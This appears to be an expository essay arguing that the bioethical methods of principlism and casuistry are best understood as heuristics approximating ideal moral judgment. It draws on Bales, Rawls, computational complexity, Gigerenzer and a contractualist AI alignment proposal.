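# Moral decision procedures as heuristics: principlism and casuistry as approximations to ideal judgment

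## Algorithms, heuristics and the two methods

Doctors, hospital ethics committees and the boards that review medical experiments have to settle hard moral questions, and they usually do so with a method rather than by starting from a complete moral theory. Two of the best-known methods come from bioethics, the field that studies moral problems in medicine and biology. Principlism involves weighing a few general principles, and casuistry involves comparing a case with others whose answers people already agree on. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about which is the better account of moral reasoning, but one can also regard both as heuristics, which are fallible but practical ways of approximating the judgment a person would reach under ideal conditions.

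A decision procedure is a set of steps for getting from the facts of a case to a verdict on what to do. A parent who takes a child's temperature before breakfast, and keeps the child home from school if it is above 38°C, is using one. An algorithm is a procedure whose every step is fixed and which guarantees the correct answer. Long division is an algorithm: anyone who follows the steps without a slip gets the right quotient, whether or not they understand why. A heuristic saves effort and is often right, but comes with no guarantee. Joining the shortest queue in a supermarket is a heuristic, and it fails when the one person ahead has a trolley full of unpriced goods. (The parent's temperature rule is a heuristic too, since a child can be ill without a fever.)

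The computer scientist Mark Humphrys describes heuristics in much the same way, as rules of thumb that search for a good answer in the time available and may fail in some situations. He adds that the measure of how good an answer is can sometimes be a heuristic too, as when a chess program scores a position halfway through a game without knowing who will win. Moral methods have the same difficulty, because nobody can check an answer directly against the ideal judgment. Nobody has an algorithm for hard moral cases either, so anyone who wants a method for them has to use a heuristic.

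### What makes an act right, and how to decide

The idea that a moral method might be only an approximation depends on a distinction Bales (1971) drew in *Act-utilitarianism* while answering critics of that theory. Act utilitarians hold that an act is right if and only if it does at least as much good as anything else the person could have done. The critics complained that nobody can live by this. Bales (1973) went through their complaints one by one in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, the Polish version of the paper.

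Some objections were about time. A person who stops to compare the benefits of saving a drowning man with the benefits of not saving him has, in effect, chosen not to save him. Other objections were about logic. Suppose someone can do A or B and wants to calculate which is better. Calculating is also an act, C, which that person could do or skip, so the choice is among A, B and C. Weighing those three is a fourth act, D, and so on without end. Richard Brandt raised a further objection, using the example of a Frenchman in wartime England whose hosts have asked everyone to keep their rooms at 50°F. The Frenchman reasons that nearly everybody will comply, so heating his own room to 70°F will make him comfortable without harming the war effort, but if everybody reasoned this way, England would lose the war.

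Defenders such as J. J. C. Smart replied to the worry about time with rules of thumb: keep promises, help people in trouble, and don't calculate when there is no time. Critics answered that the problem remained, because a utilitarian would still have to work out in each case whether to follow the rule.

Bales thought that both sides wrongly assumed that anyone who accepts the utilitarian account of what makes acts right must also accept estimating and comparing consequences as the way to decide. The right act could always be the one with the best consequences even if calculating consequences were a hopeless way to find it. Bales compared the case to physics. A person trapped in a burning building who stopped to calculate whether jumping would be fatal would die in the flames, but nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are of no help in coping with the world.

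Philosophers now usually make the point by distinguishing a decision procedure from a criterion of rightness, as Eggleston (2014) does in *Act utilitarianism*. A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone could use it to decide what to do.

On Bales's account, a criterion of rightness that is useless in an emergency can still serve as a standard for evaluating rules of thumb. A rule is good if accepting it leads people to do more of the acts that are right by that criterion. Bales also noted that people might want ethics to provide an account of the considered judgments of informed, mature people in their disinterested and reflective moments, and held that this was logically independent of both the criterion and the procedure. Treating principlism and casuistry as heuristics means evaluating them as Bales evaluates rules of thumb, but against a judgment of roughly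 that kind instead of a criterion of rightness.

Some philosophers object to so wide a gap between criterion and procedure. They think a moral theory has to be able to guide deliberation, so a standard that ordinary people cannot reason with is defective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) sets this demand against two utilitarian replies. John Stuart Mill conceded that people generally cannot do the utilitarian calculations and pointed to the secondary principles that long experience has taught them. R. M. Hare presented utilitarianism as the reasoning of "archangels", ideally informed and rational beings, unlike the rest of us. The demand seems a serious one for a theory of what makes acts right. It has less force against an ideal that people use only to check their methods, but it still has some, because an ideal that nobody can even estimate would be useless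 for that purpose.

### Where the two methods came from

Principlism began with a National Commission that the US Congress set up in 1974 to identify the ethical principles that should govern experiments on human subjects. The US health department published the commission's answer, *The Belmont Report*, in April 1979. The commissioners named respect for persons, beneficence and justice, offered these as an "analytical framework", and admitted that such principles cannot always resolve a particular problem beyond dispute. In the same year Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which covers medicine as a whole and has four principles: respect for autonomy (people's capacity to make their own decisions), beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice (sharing benefits and burdens fairly). The commission had treated avoiding harm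 as part of beneficence. Beauchamp and Childress separated the two because, in a passage that *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* reproduces, they judged duties not to injure people to be stricter than duties to help them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, Beauchamp is a rule utilitarian, who judges rules by their consequences, and Childress is a Christian deontologist, who holds that some duties do not depend on consequences.

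Casuistry, named from the Latin *casus* (case), is much older than principlism. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Jonsen and Toulmin traced the practice from antiquity through its peak in the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries to its fall into disrepute from the mid-seventeenth. Blaise Pascal did much to discredit it in the *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), which attacked Jesuit confessors for reasoning their way to lenient verdicts, and in ordinary English "casuistry" still means clever excuse-making. Jonsen and Toulmin argued that the fault lay in the abuse of the method. They held that moral understanding lies chiefly in recognizing typical examples of cruelty, fairness, lying and so on, which even a small child can judge at a glance. Casuists call such an example a paradigm case, meaning one whose right answer is so widely agreed that other cases can be compared with it.

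The modern revival of casuistry came out of the same commission as principlism, and founders of the two supposedly rival methods worked on its Belmont Report. Albert Jonsen was a commissioner and Stephen Toulmin a staff philosopher. Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi (2022), in *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles*, found that Toulmin wrote the first draft and that Beauchamp, who succeeded him on the staff, revised the parts about justice.

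Toulmin (1982) recalled in *Equity and Principles* that the eleven commissioners came close to agreement on almost everything, including quite detailed recommendations, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with easier ones. When they asked which principles justified the result, the Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones, and "they could not agree why they agreed about it". Toulmin concluded that they were surer of their shared verdicts than of the principles meant to support them.

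This is one insider's memory of one committee, and agreement among eleven people who met every month for nearly four years does not show that they were right. Still, the committee is a useful example of how people with quite different principles can reach the same verdict. We would expect such agreement if they were all approaching a common target, but also if they shared a culture or had grown used to each other.

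### Considered judgment and reflective equilibrium

A considered judgment is a moral judgment that someone makes calmly, with the relevant facts and without a personal stake. The term is John Rawls's. Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994), describes considered judgments as the convictions that people hold with the most confidence and believe to be the least biased. His examples are the rejection of racial discrimination, religious intolerance and political favouritism. A judgment that a tired surgeon snaps at a colleague does not qualify, even if it is correct.

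A person's considered judgments can conflict with each other and with the principles that person holds. Reflective equilibrium is Rawls's name for the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and case judgments to each other until they fit, with neither automatically taking priority. Suppose a doctor believes that patients should always hear the whole truth at once. She then meets a man who has just come round from surgery, confused and frightened, and she is confident that his prognosis can wait until morning. She can give up that judgment, or she can narrow the principle to allow a short delay for a patient who cannot yet take the news in. If she narrows it, she has to test the new version against other cases, and change it again if it turns out to excuse a colleague who puts off telling a patient for three weeks. In wide reflective equilibrium, she would also bring in background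 theories, such as theories of what a person is or what a fair society looks like.

Beauchamp and Childress have adopted wide reflective equilibrium to justify principles, but they treat a core of common morality as a foundation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bioethics, John Arras objects that this core should be as open to revision as everything else.

Considered judgments can also be wrong without the people who make them noticing. In 1803 the English physician Thomas Percival, who wrote the first developed account of health care ethics, held that a patient loses the right to a truthful answer when the answer might kill him. Percival was neither careless nor self-interested, but most medical ethicists today would give the patient's right far more weight. A method must therefore aim for something better than what thoughtful people currently believe. The ideal judgment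 is the one a person would reach with full information, full consistency and no bias. Philosophers disagree about how to specify those conditions, and considered judgment is the closest thing to ideal judgment that anyone can consult.

### The thesis

A method *M* takes a case as someone has described it, *c*, and gives a verdict *M(c)*, such as that an act is required, permitted or forbidden. Ideal judgment, *J*, would give the verdict *J(c)* on the same case. The thesis is that principlism and casuistry are both such methods, and that each is good to the extent that *M(c)* matches *J(c)* over the cases its users meet, with an amount of effort those users can manage.

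A heuristic is judged partly by the time and effort it takes, so the best method for one user may be a poor one for another. Suppose one method matches the ideal judgment in 90 cases out of 100 but takes a committee a week, while another matches it in 80 and takes ten minutes. A hospital writing a policy should use the slower method, but a doctor with a bleeding patient should use the faster one. A heuristic is also judged over many cases, so one bad verdict does not refute it.

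One can accept the thesis without holding that the methods make acts right. If an ethics committee works through the four principles and concludes that a treatment should stop, that conclusion is evidence, perhaps strong evidence, of what the ideal judgment would be. But following the procedure properly does not make stopping the treatment right. The thesis also leaves open whether ideal judgment makes acts right or only detects that they are.

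The methods' founders might object to calling them heuristics. Beauchamp writes that the principles, where they state obligations, are firm rather than "mere rules of thumb", and give way only when a competing obligation outweighs them. This is compatible with treating the methods as heuristics, provided we distinguish the principles from the method of applying them. The duty not to harm a patient can be real even though a committee may err in weighing it against other duties.

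Radical casuists, who think principles only summarize people's responses to cases, resist this view for a different reason. They think moral knowledge lies in the settled cases, and a verdict has nothing further to approximate. But even if every settled case is beyond doubt, someone still has to judge whether a new case is like one of them, and people sometimes judge this wrongly.

A bigger worry is that, on this thesis, only a method's verdicts count. Two methods that reach the same answer for entirely different reasons score the same, although a patient's family may care a great deal about the reasons. The commissioners' experience illustrates this limitation.

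### A case to try the methods on

Both methods can be applied to the same invented case. A 16-year-old girl is in hospital with internal bleeding. She belongs to the Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination that teaches its members to refuse blood transfusions, and she refuses one. Her doctors put her chance of survival at 95% with a transfusion and 60% without one. She understands the consequences of refusing. Her parents share her faith. The doctors have to decide whether to respect her refusal or give her blood against her will.

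On those figures, refusing blood raises her risk of death from 5% to 40%. Yet most patients like her would survive without it, and overriding her would mean forcing on her something her religion forbids to avert a death that might never have happened. Most doctors would feel bound to accept her decision if she were 40, but at 4 she would be too young to make one. The National Commission took respect for persons to include a duty to acknowledge autonomy and a duty to protect people whose autonomy is diminished, and observed that the capacity for self-determination matures over a person's life. Because she is 16, it is hard to say which of those duties doctors owe her.

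## Why a moral method cannot be run as an algorithm

It is easy to give a moral method the fixed steps of an algorithm, but nobody could guarantee that those steps would lead to the right choice. For example, a hospital could score each treatment from −3 to +3 under each of the four principles, add up the scores and choose the treatment with the highest total. Once someone had entered the scores, a spreadsheet could add them up and pick the treatment.

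There are three arguments that no moral method will ever come with such a guarantee. The first is that principles don't determine how they should be applied, the second is that exact answers take too long to compute, and the third is that some moral questions have no computable answer. The first two are correct within limits, but the third does not follow from the mathematics used to support it.

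### Principles do not settle their own application

In *The Abuse of Casuistry*, Jonsen and Toulmin objected to philosophers who treat ethics like geometry, deducing answers from principles the way theorems are deduced from axioms. They argued that no moral principle settles a case regardless of the other facts. "Never lie" fails when a murderer asks where his victim is hiding. They also worried that people who think a principle is absolute stop looking at the details of the case.

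An algorithm could include exceptions to its rules. "Respect a patient's refusal of treatment" could become "respect it if the patient is at least 16 and can explain the consequences". But someone would still have to decide what counts as explaining. If a 16-year-old Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion and says, "I might die, but God will look after me," has she explained the consequences, or shown that she doesn't really believe in them? The hospital could write another rule to cover her answer, but someone would have to interpret that rule too. Immanuel Kant pointed out in 1781 that each rule for applying rules would need another rule, without end, and concluded that judgment is a talent that can be practised but not taught.

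Beauchamp and Childress accept that their principles need judgment. But in *Judgement and the role of the metaphysics of values in medical ethics*, Thornton (2006) argued that their approach can become "crudely algorithmic" in practice, and that parts of their book encourage this misreading. The spreadsheet is an extreme version of it. A student makes the same mistake by writing a paragraph under each of the four headings and then treating the conclusion as if it followed from them.

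There is some evidence that people do not decide cases by applying fixed weights to principles. *The four principles* (2012) describes a study in which people weighted non-maleficence about twice as heavily as any other principle when considering the principles in the abstract. But those weights did not predict what the same people chose in specific scenarios. This may be because the scenarios did not set the principles against each other sharply enough, so the evidence is weak. Even a stronger result would not settle whether people ought to use fixed weights.

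Thornton's remedy is to add a particularist account of what constrains moral judgment. Particularists hold that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. The fact that an act would give someone pleasure is usually a reason to do it, but a torturer's pleasure is no reason to let him continue. If moral reasons work this way in general, no list of principles will be complete. Furlan's *Principlism uncodifiability and the problem of specification* considers this "uncodifiability thesis" as a challenge to principlists who hope to keep narrowing their principles until they cover every case.

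*Taking Embodiment Seriously in Ethics and Political Philosophy* sets out a reply from generalists, who think that morality rests on principles. They can write the relevant context into the principle, which makes it longer but still a principle. Particularists answer that nobody can codify all the exceptions in advance, and that the most anyone can have is a (potentially very long) list of features that might make a difference.

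Principlism as it stands is not an algorithm, whichever side of this dispute is right. Nobody has written the complete principles that generalists think possible, and if somebody did, users would still have to recognize when a patient was "competent" or a risk "reasonable".

However, the argument leaves open whether a computer program could judge moral cases. A program that has learned from thousands of past verdicts may contain no explicit principles, in which case it would not need an endless series of rules for applying them. It would follow fixed steps and always give an answer, but the answer would not be guaranteed to be correct, especially in cases unlike those it had learned from. The program would therefore be a heuristic, and testing would be needed to find out how often its verdicts matched those of experts.

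### The cost of exact answers

Even if someone found a complete moral theory that gave a number for how good every outcome is, computing exact answers from it could take too long. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) examined moral theories using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

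The doctors treating the girl who refuses blood might have four measures available. They could operate to stop the bleeding, give her a drug that helps blood to clot, talk to her without her parents, or ask a judge to authorize a transfusion. To make things as easy as possible, suppose that an oracle tells them instantly how good the result of any plan would be. (Stenseke gives his imaginary consequentialist the same help.)

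The doctors have to ask about every combination of the four measures, because the measures affect each other. The drug, for example, might achieve little by itself and a great deal after an operation. Each measure is either in the plan or out of it, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, or 15 if they leave out doing nothing. If each measure did a fixed amount of good whatever else the doctors did, they could ask four questions, one about each measure, and take all the ones that help.

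Order matters too, because the girl may refuse to talk to doctors who have already gone to a judge. There are 4 plans with one measure, 4 × 3 = 12 with two, 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 with three and another 24 with all four, which makes 64. That is still manageable, but the numbers grow quickly:

| Measures available | Plans, ignoring order | Plans, counting order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
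| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 billion billion |

At a billion questions a second, the plans in the bottom right corner would take about 210 years. Faster computers help little, because doubling the speed lets the doctors consider only one more measure in the same time, even if they ignore the order of the measures.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Finding the best plan fails this test because the number of possible plans grows like 2 to the power *n*, or faster if order counts. Stenseke collects many results of this kind. If, as nearly all computer scientists believe, a large family of hard problems has no fast solution, then it is intractable to calculate or even approximate probabilities in an arbitrary network of causes and effects, or to check whether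 a set of statements in simple logic can all be true together. Ideal judgment requires full consistency, but a person with 100 logically entangled beliefs might, in the worst case, have no practical way to find out whether they contradict each other.

Lindner and colleagues, whose work Stenseke cites, found that the time needed to check a plan against a set of duties grew only in proportion to the plan's size, while the utilitarian check was intractable. But a rule of the form "if X, do Y" is easy to apply only for someone who can already recognize X and knows that Y is right whenever X occurs. Reynolds (2005), in *On the computational complexity of action evaluations*, put consequentialism and deontology in equivalent complexity classes. Such results depend a good deal on how a researcher turns a moral theory into a computing problem, so it seems a mistake to assign a single complexity to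 utilitarianism or to Kant's ethics.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That seems right if "perfect" means always finding the exact best answer to problems of any size. But most of these results concern the worst case, and he acknowledges that intractability matters little when the problem is certain to stay small. An ethics committee rarely has more than half a dozen options and can go through four principles in an afternoon.

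Computational complexity is a fairly weak objection to running principlism or casuistry step by step, but a much stronger one to computing the ideal judgment directly. Even a committee that knew exactly what full information and full consistency required could not do the computation needed to achieve them, and would need a less demanding method. Settling for an approximation also raises a moral question because, as Stenseke notes, someone has to decide how far from the best answer is acceptable.

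### Are moral questions uncomputable?

An intractable problem may have an algorithm that takes too long, but an uncomputable problem has no algorithm at all, even for a computer with unlimited time. The best-known example is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever. If such a checking program existed, a programmer could write another program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

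Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses Turing's proof to argue that machines which learn their moral principles from examples cannot be moral agents. He imagines a military drone that has already decided to bomb an airbase when its sensors detect civilians nearby. The drone must weigh destroying the aircraft against limiting civilian casualties and obeying international law. If its calculation never ends, it will bomb the base without having decided whether it still should. Passamonti holds that a moral agent must be able to reach a decision in every case, and argues that, because of the halting problem, no "Moral Checking Machine" could establish beforehand that the drone always will.

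This doesn't follow. Turing showed that no single checker can determine, for every program, whether it will finish, but programmers can often prove that a particular program will. A program that goes through a list of four principles once and then stops, for example, will obviously finish. Even if nobody understands how the drone's software works, its designers could add a timer that calls off the attack if there is no decision within two seconds. The timer would keep the drone from getting stuck without anyone having to solve the halting problem, though calling off the attack might be the wrong choice.

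Passamonti concedes that some of the drone's decisions may be computable. He also assumes that a human operator would always reach a decision. People often reach one by ending their deliberation when they run out of time, and a machine can do that too.

Some problems in formal models of ethics are uncomputable. Stenseke lists planning over an unlimited future with incomplete information, and a question about consistency in one logic of obligation. But these are infinite families of problems. For any finite set of yes-or-no cases that have correct answers, a table of those answers is trivially an algorithm. The moral cases that anyone could describe in under a hundred pages form a finite (though enormous) set. Nobody knows what to write in the table for hard moral cases, but no theorem about computers shows that people could never find out.

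### Whether shortcuts are second best

A heuristic at least gives an answer in time. People disagree about whether a simple method can also be more accurate than a thorough one.

In 2005, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described moral heuristics as shortcuts that usually work but sometimes misfire. "Never do anything that could kill a child" is a good rule for most parents on most days. It misfires when a parent uses it to refuse a vaccine that kills one child in a million during an outbreak of a disease that kills one in a thousand. On this view, careful calculation is the standard, and a heuristic is a second-best substitute for people who can't or won't do it. Barbara Fried objected that it is hard to tell a moral shortcut from a principle that matters in its own right.

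In *Moral Satisficing*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2010) defines a heuristic as a mental process that ignores some of the available information and does not try to compute a maximum. He borrows a distinction from the statistician Jimmy Savage between small worlds, where people know all the options, consequences and probabilities, and large worlds, where they don't. Roulette is a small world, but most moral life takes place in large ones. Gigerenzer's example of what goes wrong when people calculate in a large world is Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Neither Pascal nor atheists who run the calculation in reverse can know the probabilities, so each side can choose numbers that give the answer it already wanted.

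Gigerenzer also claims that a heuristic can be more accurate than a complex calculation, as well as quicker. This is possible because a method can go wrong in two ways. Bias is how far its average answer is from the truth. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average when it learns from different evidence. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance.

For example, suppose a hospital has to compensate a volunteer injured in an experiment, and the ideal judgment would be $60,000. One method is always to pay a year's average wages, which come to $50,000. In thousands of dollars, its bias is −10 and its variance is zero, so its average squared error is 100. Another method considers twelve features of the injury, with weights the hospital derived from a few past awards. Depending on which awards are in the files, it gives $45,000 or $75,000 with equal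 probability. These average $60,000, so the method has no bias, but each answer is 15 away from the average, so its variance and average squared error are both 225, more than twice the error of the simpler method.

Four times as many past awards would typically halve the scatter. The complex method would then give $52,500 or $67,500, its average squared error would be about 56, and it would beat the crude rule. So which method is better depends on how much good evidence there is. This fits Gigerenzer's view that heuristics are good or bad only relative to the environment where people use them.

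The example assumes that everyone knows the ideal answer is $60,000. Gigerenzer relies on his research with Henry Brighton, which concerned predictions that could be checked against the facts. Moral verdicts are much harder to check, so the research shows that a simple moral method could be more accurate than a thorough one, but not that any particular one is. Gigerenzer and Sunstein also disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that heuristics sometimes fail, and Gigerenzer says that they can do better or worse than a full calculation.

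Gigerenzer has another argument, which is a bigger threat to the idea of approximating an ideal. It draws on the theorem of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. The theorem states that if the best outcome requires several conditions to hold together and one of them can't be met, meeting the rest is in general no longer the best thing to do. A corollary is that meeting more of the conditions may improve things, worsen them or make no difference.

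A doctor may have learned from an old textbook that an operation kills 10% of patients, when the true figure is 20%. She also doubles every risk she mentions, out of caution, so her patients hear the right number. If a colleague persuades her to stop doubling but doesn't replace the textbook, her patients will be worse informed even though she has one fewer fault.

Ideal judgment also has several conditions, so the theorem shows that a committee that can't get full information has no guarantee that becoming more consistent will bring it closer to the ideal verdict.

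Gigerenzer goes further and concludes that maximization can't be a sound gold standard in large worlds. That seems too strong, because the theorem presupposes a standard for ranking outcomes. It does undermine the assumption that a method that looks more like ideal reasoning will give verdicts closer to those of ideal reasoning. Principlism and casuistry can both survive this, provided that people judge them by how closely their verdicts, rather than their steps, match those of a perfect judge.

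### Cheaper approximations to an ideal agreement

If the best heuristic depends on the situation, people also need a way of choosing among heuristics. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose one for AI systems, though it draws on research into how people make moral decisions. Their ideal is contractualist, meaning that the right decision is the one everybody affected would agree to if they had perfect information and unlimited time to negotiate. Such an agreement is rarely possible to reach or even to work out, so they suggest approximating it.

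The approximations save effort in two ways. They can simplify the process, so that someone imagines the negotiation or reuses the result of an earlier one instead of bringing everyone together. They can also simplify what the agreement is about, so that people agree on general rules, or on how much weight to give each person's welfare, instead of negotiating every case separately. Actual negotiation about a single case is the most accurate method and takes the most effort, while following an existing rule takes the least. Precedents fall in between. They are earlier agreements about single cases that people reuse, which makes them the closest thing in the scheme to casuistry.

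A town might have a rule against noise after 10 p.m., which is a reasonable summary of what neighbours would usually agree to. But if a family invites all its neighbours to a New Year's Eve party and they are happy for it to go on late, enforcing the rule would defeat its purpose. An official who considered what the neighbours would agree to would let the party continue.

Levine and colleagues suggest choosing the method *m* that maximizes

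E[ Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x) − C(m, x) ]

Here *x* is the arrangement the method leads to, Δu₁ is how much the first person gains from it compared with no cooperation, and so on for all *N* people. *C* is the resources the method uses, including those needed to think and to find out what people want. *E* means the expected value, since whoever is choosing doesn't know exactly what others want. Multiplying the gains, an idea from the mathematician John Nash, favours arrangements that benefit everybody, because the product is zero if anyone gains nothing.

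Suppose that a decision affects two people, and that following the rule takes 1 unit of effort while imagining a negotiation takes 5. The value of each method is the product of the two people's gains minus the effort. In an ordinary case, both methods lead to gains of 3 and 4, so the rule is worth 12 − 1 = 11 and the imagined negotiation 12 − 5 = 7. In an unusual case, the negotiation is still worth 7, but the rule leads to gains of only 1 and 2, so it is worth 2 − 1 = 1. If the probability that the case is unusual is *p*, the rule has an expected value of 11 − 10*p*. The official should therefore imagine the negotiation if *p* is above 0.4, and otherwise follow the rule.

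One problem with this formula is that its answer depends on the units. If we measured one person's gains on a scale with twice as many points, every product would double while the costs stayed the same, and the threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 although nothing in the world had changed. Somebody still has to decide how much thinking a given benefit is worth, and the formula doesn't help with that.

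The other problem is that choosing a method also takes thought. One might have to carry out an imagined negotiation to know what it would achieve. Critics raised the same regress against act utilitarians. In practice Levine and colleagues avoid it by using rough signs, such as how unusual the case is and how much is at stake. This is sensible, but these signs are themselves a heuristic, so they don't guarantee the right choice of method either.

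They tested this by giving language models 240 cases, half easy and half hard. In the hard cases, helping everyone involved meant breaking a common rule, such as the rule against opening a colleague's protected file without permission. Models instructed to follow rules wrote little and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models instructed to imagine a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the most. Models instructed to choose a method first came in between, and tended to use the longer reasoning only for the hard cases.

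The researchers defined the correct answers by the contractualist ideal that the imagined negotiation was meant to approximate, so the negotiation's high score is little evidence that it finds the morally right answer. The experiment is better evidence that a rough judgment of a case's difficulty can save effort without losing much accuracy. The researchers also say that people with a different ideal could use the same approach. To compare principlism with casuistry, one would replace the product of gains with the value of matching the ideal judgment, and subtract the effort each method takes, as before.

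## Choosing the judgment that a method should match

Levine and colleagues had to choose an ideal before they could mark their language models right or wrong, and anyone who wants to test principlism or casuistry has to do the same. The definition of ideal judgment does not specify who the judge is, what he or she cares about, or how anyone else could learn the verdict. Philosophers have filled in these details in several ways, but in general, the more perfect they make the judge, the harder it is to find out what the judge would decide.

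### Competent judges

Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, started with judges one could actually meet. A competent judge needs only normal intelligence, because Rawls thought that moral insight is not limited to brilliant people. She knows the facts of the case and what an average intelligent person knows about the world. She is reasonable, which means that she follows evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, and tries to allow for her own prejudices. She also understands the interests at stake, either from experience or by imagining what they mean to the people who have them. A doctor treating the girl who refuses blood would have to imagine believing that God forbids a transfusion, and not just ask how much he would mind having one himself.

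Rawls did not require a competent judge to accept any particular principles. He wanted to argue that a principle is reasonable partly because competent judges decide as if they were following it, and that argument would be circular if judges had to accept the principle to count as competent.

Competent judges have bad days, so Rawls also set seven conditions for counting one of their decisions as a considered judgment:

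1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way rather than the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from the decision.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, and preferably an ordinary one that isn't especially difficult.
4. The judge has looked into the facts carefully, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
5. The judge feels certain.
6. Competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way.
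7. The judge did not reach the decision by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

The seventh condition also guards against circularity. A principle is bound to fit decisions that people reached by applying it, so the fit would not be evidence for the principle.

Rawls then looked for principles that any competent person could apply to the same cases to get the same verdict on each as the judges had reached without them. This is very close to asking how often *M(c)* matches *J(c)*, where *J* is the judges' considered judgments.

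The conditions exclude most of the cases for which people need a method. The girl's case is excluded because it is invented. Even if it were real, it would be difficult, her doctors would not feel certain, and competent judges would probably disagree about it, so there would be no considered judgment to match. Rawls proposed extending the principles that fit the easy cases to the hard ones, and trusting them more if competent judges accepted the results after discussion. This seems reasonable, although a method that does well on easy cases may still do badly on hard ones.

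Rawls also did not treat considered judgments as final. People often blame others for traits that those people could not have changed even if they had wanted to. When somebody points this out, many withdraw the blame rather than give up the principle that such blame is unfair. Rawls hoped that in such cases one could usually also find the source of the mistake, such as a false belief or a narrow bias.

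### Ideal observers and better-informed people

One way to get a verdict on every case is to imagine a better judge. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is, roughly, to claim that any ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine all of them at once, has no stake in the outcome and no special attachment to anyone, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. (If the observer had to know the moral facts as well, the definition would go round in a circle.)

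We can't consult the ideal observer, so we have to guess how it would react. This is hard because a being who could feel the force of every patient's experience at once would be very unlike a normal human, and people who try will tend to assume it shares their own opinions. A Jehovah's Witness and a trauma surgeon could each sincerely claim that the ideal observer agrees with them about a blood transfusion.

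Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, use a less demanding version. Their observer has to be informed, rational and impartial, because these qualities exclude ignorance, confusion and bias, which most people already recognize as sources of error. They treat the observer's disapproval as evidence that an act is wrong, not as what makes it wrong. The question then becomes what actual people would judge if they knew more, thought more clearly and were impartial.

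Their model is an argument that Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice, made in the 1970s. He held that most Americans knew too little about the death penalty to judge its morality, and that with better information they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg regard this "Marshall hypothesis" as confirmed and cite a test that Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar published in 1976. One test is weak evidence for a claim about a whole country, but the hypothesis does show how researchers can investigate ideal judgment. They can give people different amounts of information about a case and see whether the verdicts change. If a verdict changes when people learn something they consider relevant, the original verdict depended on ignorance.

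Confusion is harder to detect. Suppose a participant choosing which of two patients should get a kidney gives great weight to the patients' drinking when the researchers describe nine features of each patient, but not when they describe three. She may be overwhelmed by the detail, or she may reasonably think that drinking matters more in combination with some of the other six features. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that these explanations are not easy to tell apart.

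More information also leaves some disagreements unresolved. A person who supports execution because she thinks murderers deserve to die could learn everything about deterrence without changing her mind. Somebody also has to decide which influences are distortions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that they are not imposing outside standards, since nearly everyone criticizes opponents for being ignorant or biased. They are right about the general list of distortions, but people will still argue over what counts as one in a given case. For example, they might disagree about whether a doctor's horror at watching a teenager bleed to death is excessive emotion or a proper response to what is at stake.

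### What survives reflection

Reflective equilibrium requires more work from the person judging. In the version that DeGrazia and Millum set out for bioethics in *Methodology*, people first discard their unreliable beliefs about cases and principles. These include beliefs they are unsure of, beliefs they formed in a hurry or in anger, and self-serving beliefs, such as an adulterer's conviction that adultery is harmless. They then make the remaining beliefs fit together.

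Many theories can fit the same judgments, just as infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so consistency alone is not enough to choose between them. DeGrazia and Millum therefore also look for theories that are plausible in themselves, cover many cases and are simple. They illustrate this with the principle that someone acts involuntarily if an external cause makes them act. A person who agrees to tutor a student for a reasonable fee has an external cause, the money, but obviously acts voluntarily. Limiting the principle to causes that the person does not endorse is a better repair than adding "unless they want a tutoring job", because one can test the limited principle on other cases, while the added exception only removes this counterexample.

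DeGrazia and Millum consider principlism and casuistry to be variants of reflective equilibrium that give different weight to principles and to cases. If they are right, checking either one against reflective equilibrium means comparing a quick version of a method with a slow one. This check is worth doing, but it won't reveal errors that both versions share.

Critics have long complained that the conclusions people reach through reflective equilibrium depend on the beliefs they start with. DeGrazia and Millum largely concede this. They claim only that the method shows people what to conclude about new or difficult questions given what they already believe, not that it leads to moral truth. They deny that this makes the method conservative. The view that women have a lower moral status than men, for example, became untenable because it contradicted what most people thought gave anyone moral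 status.

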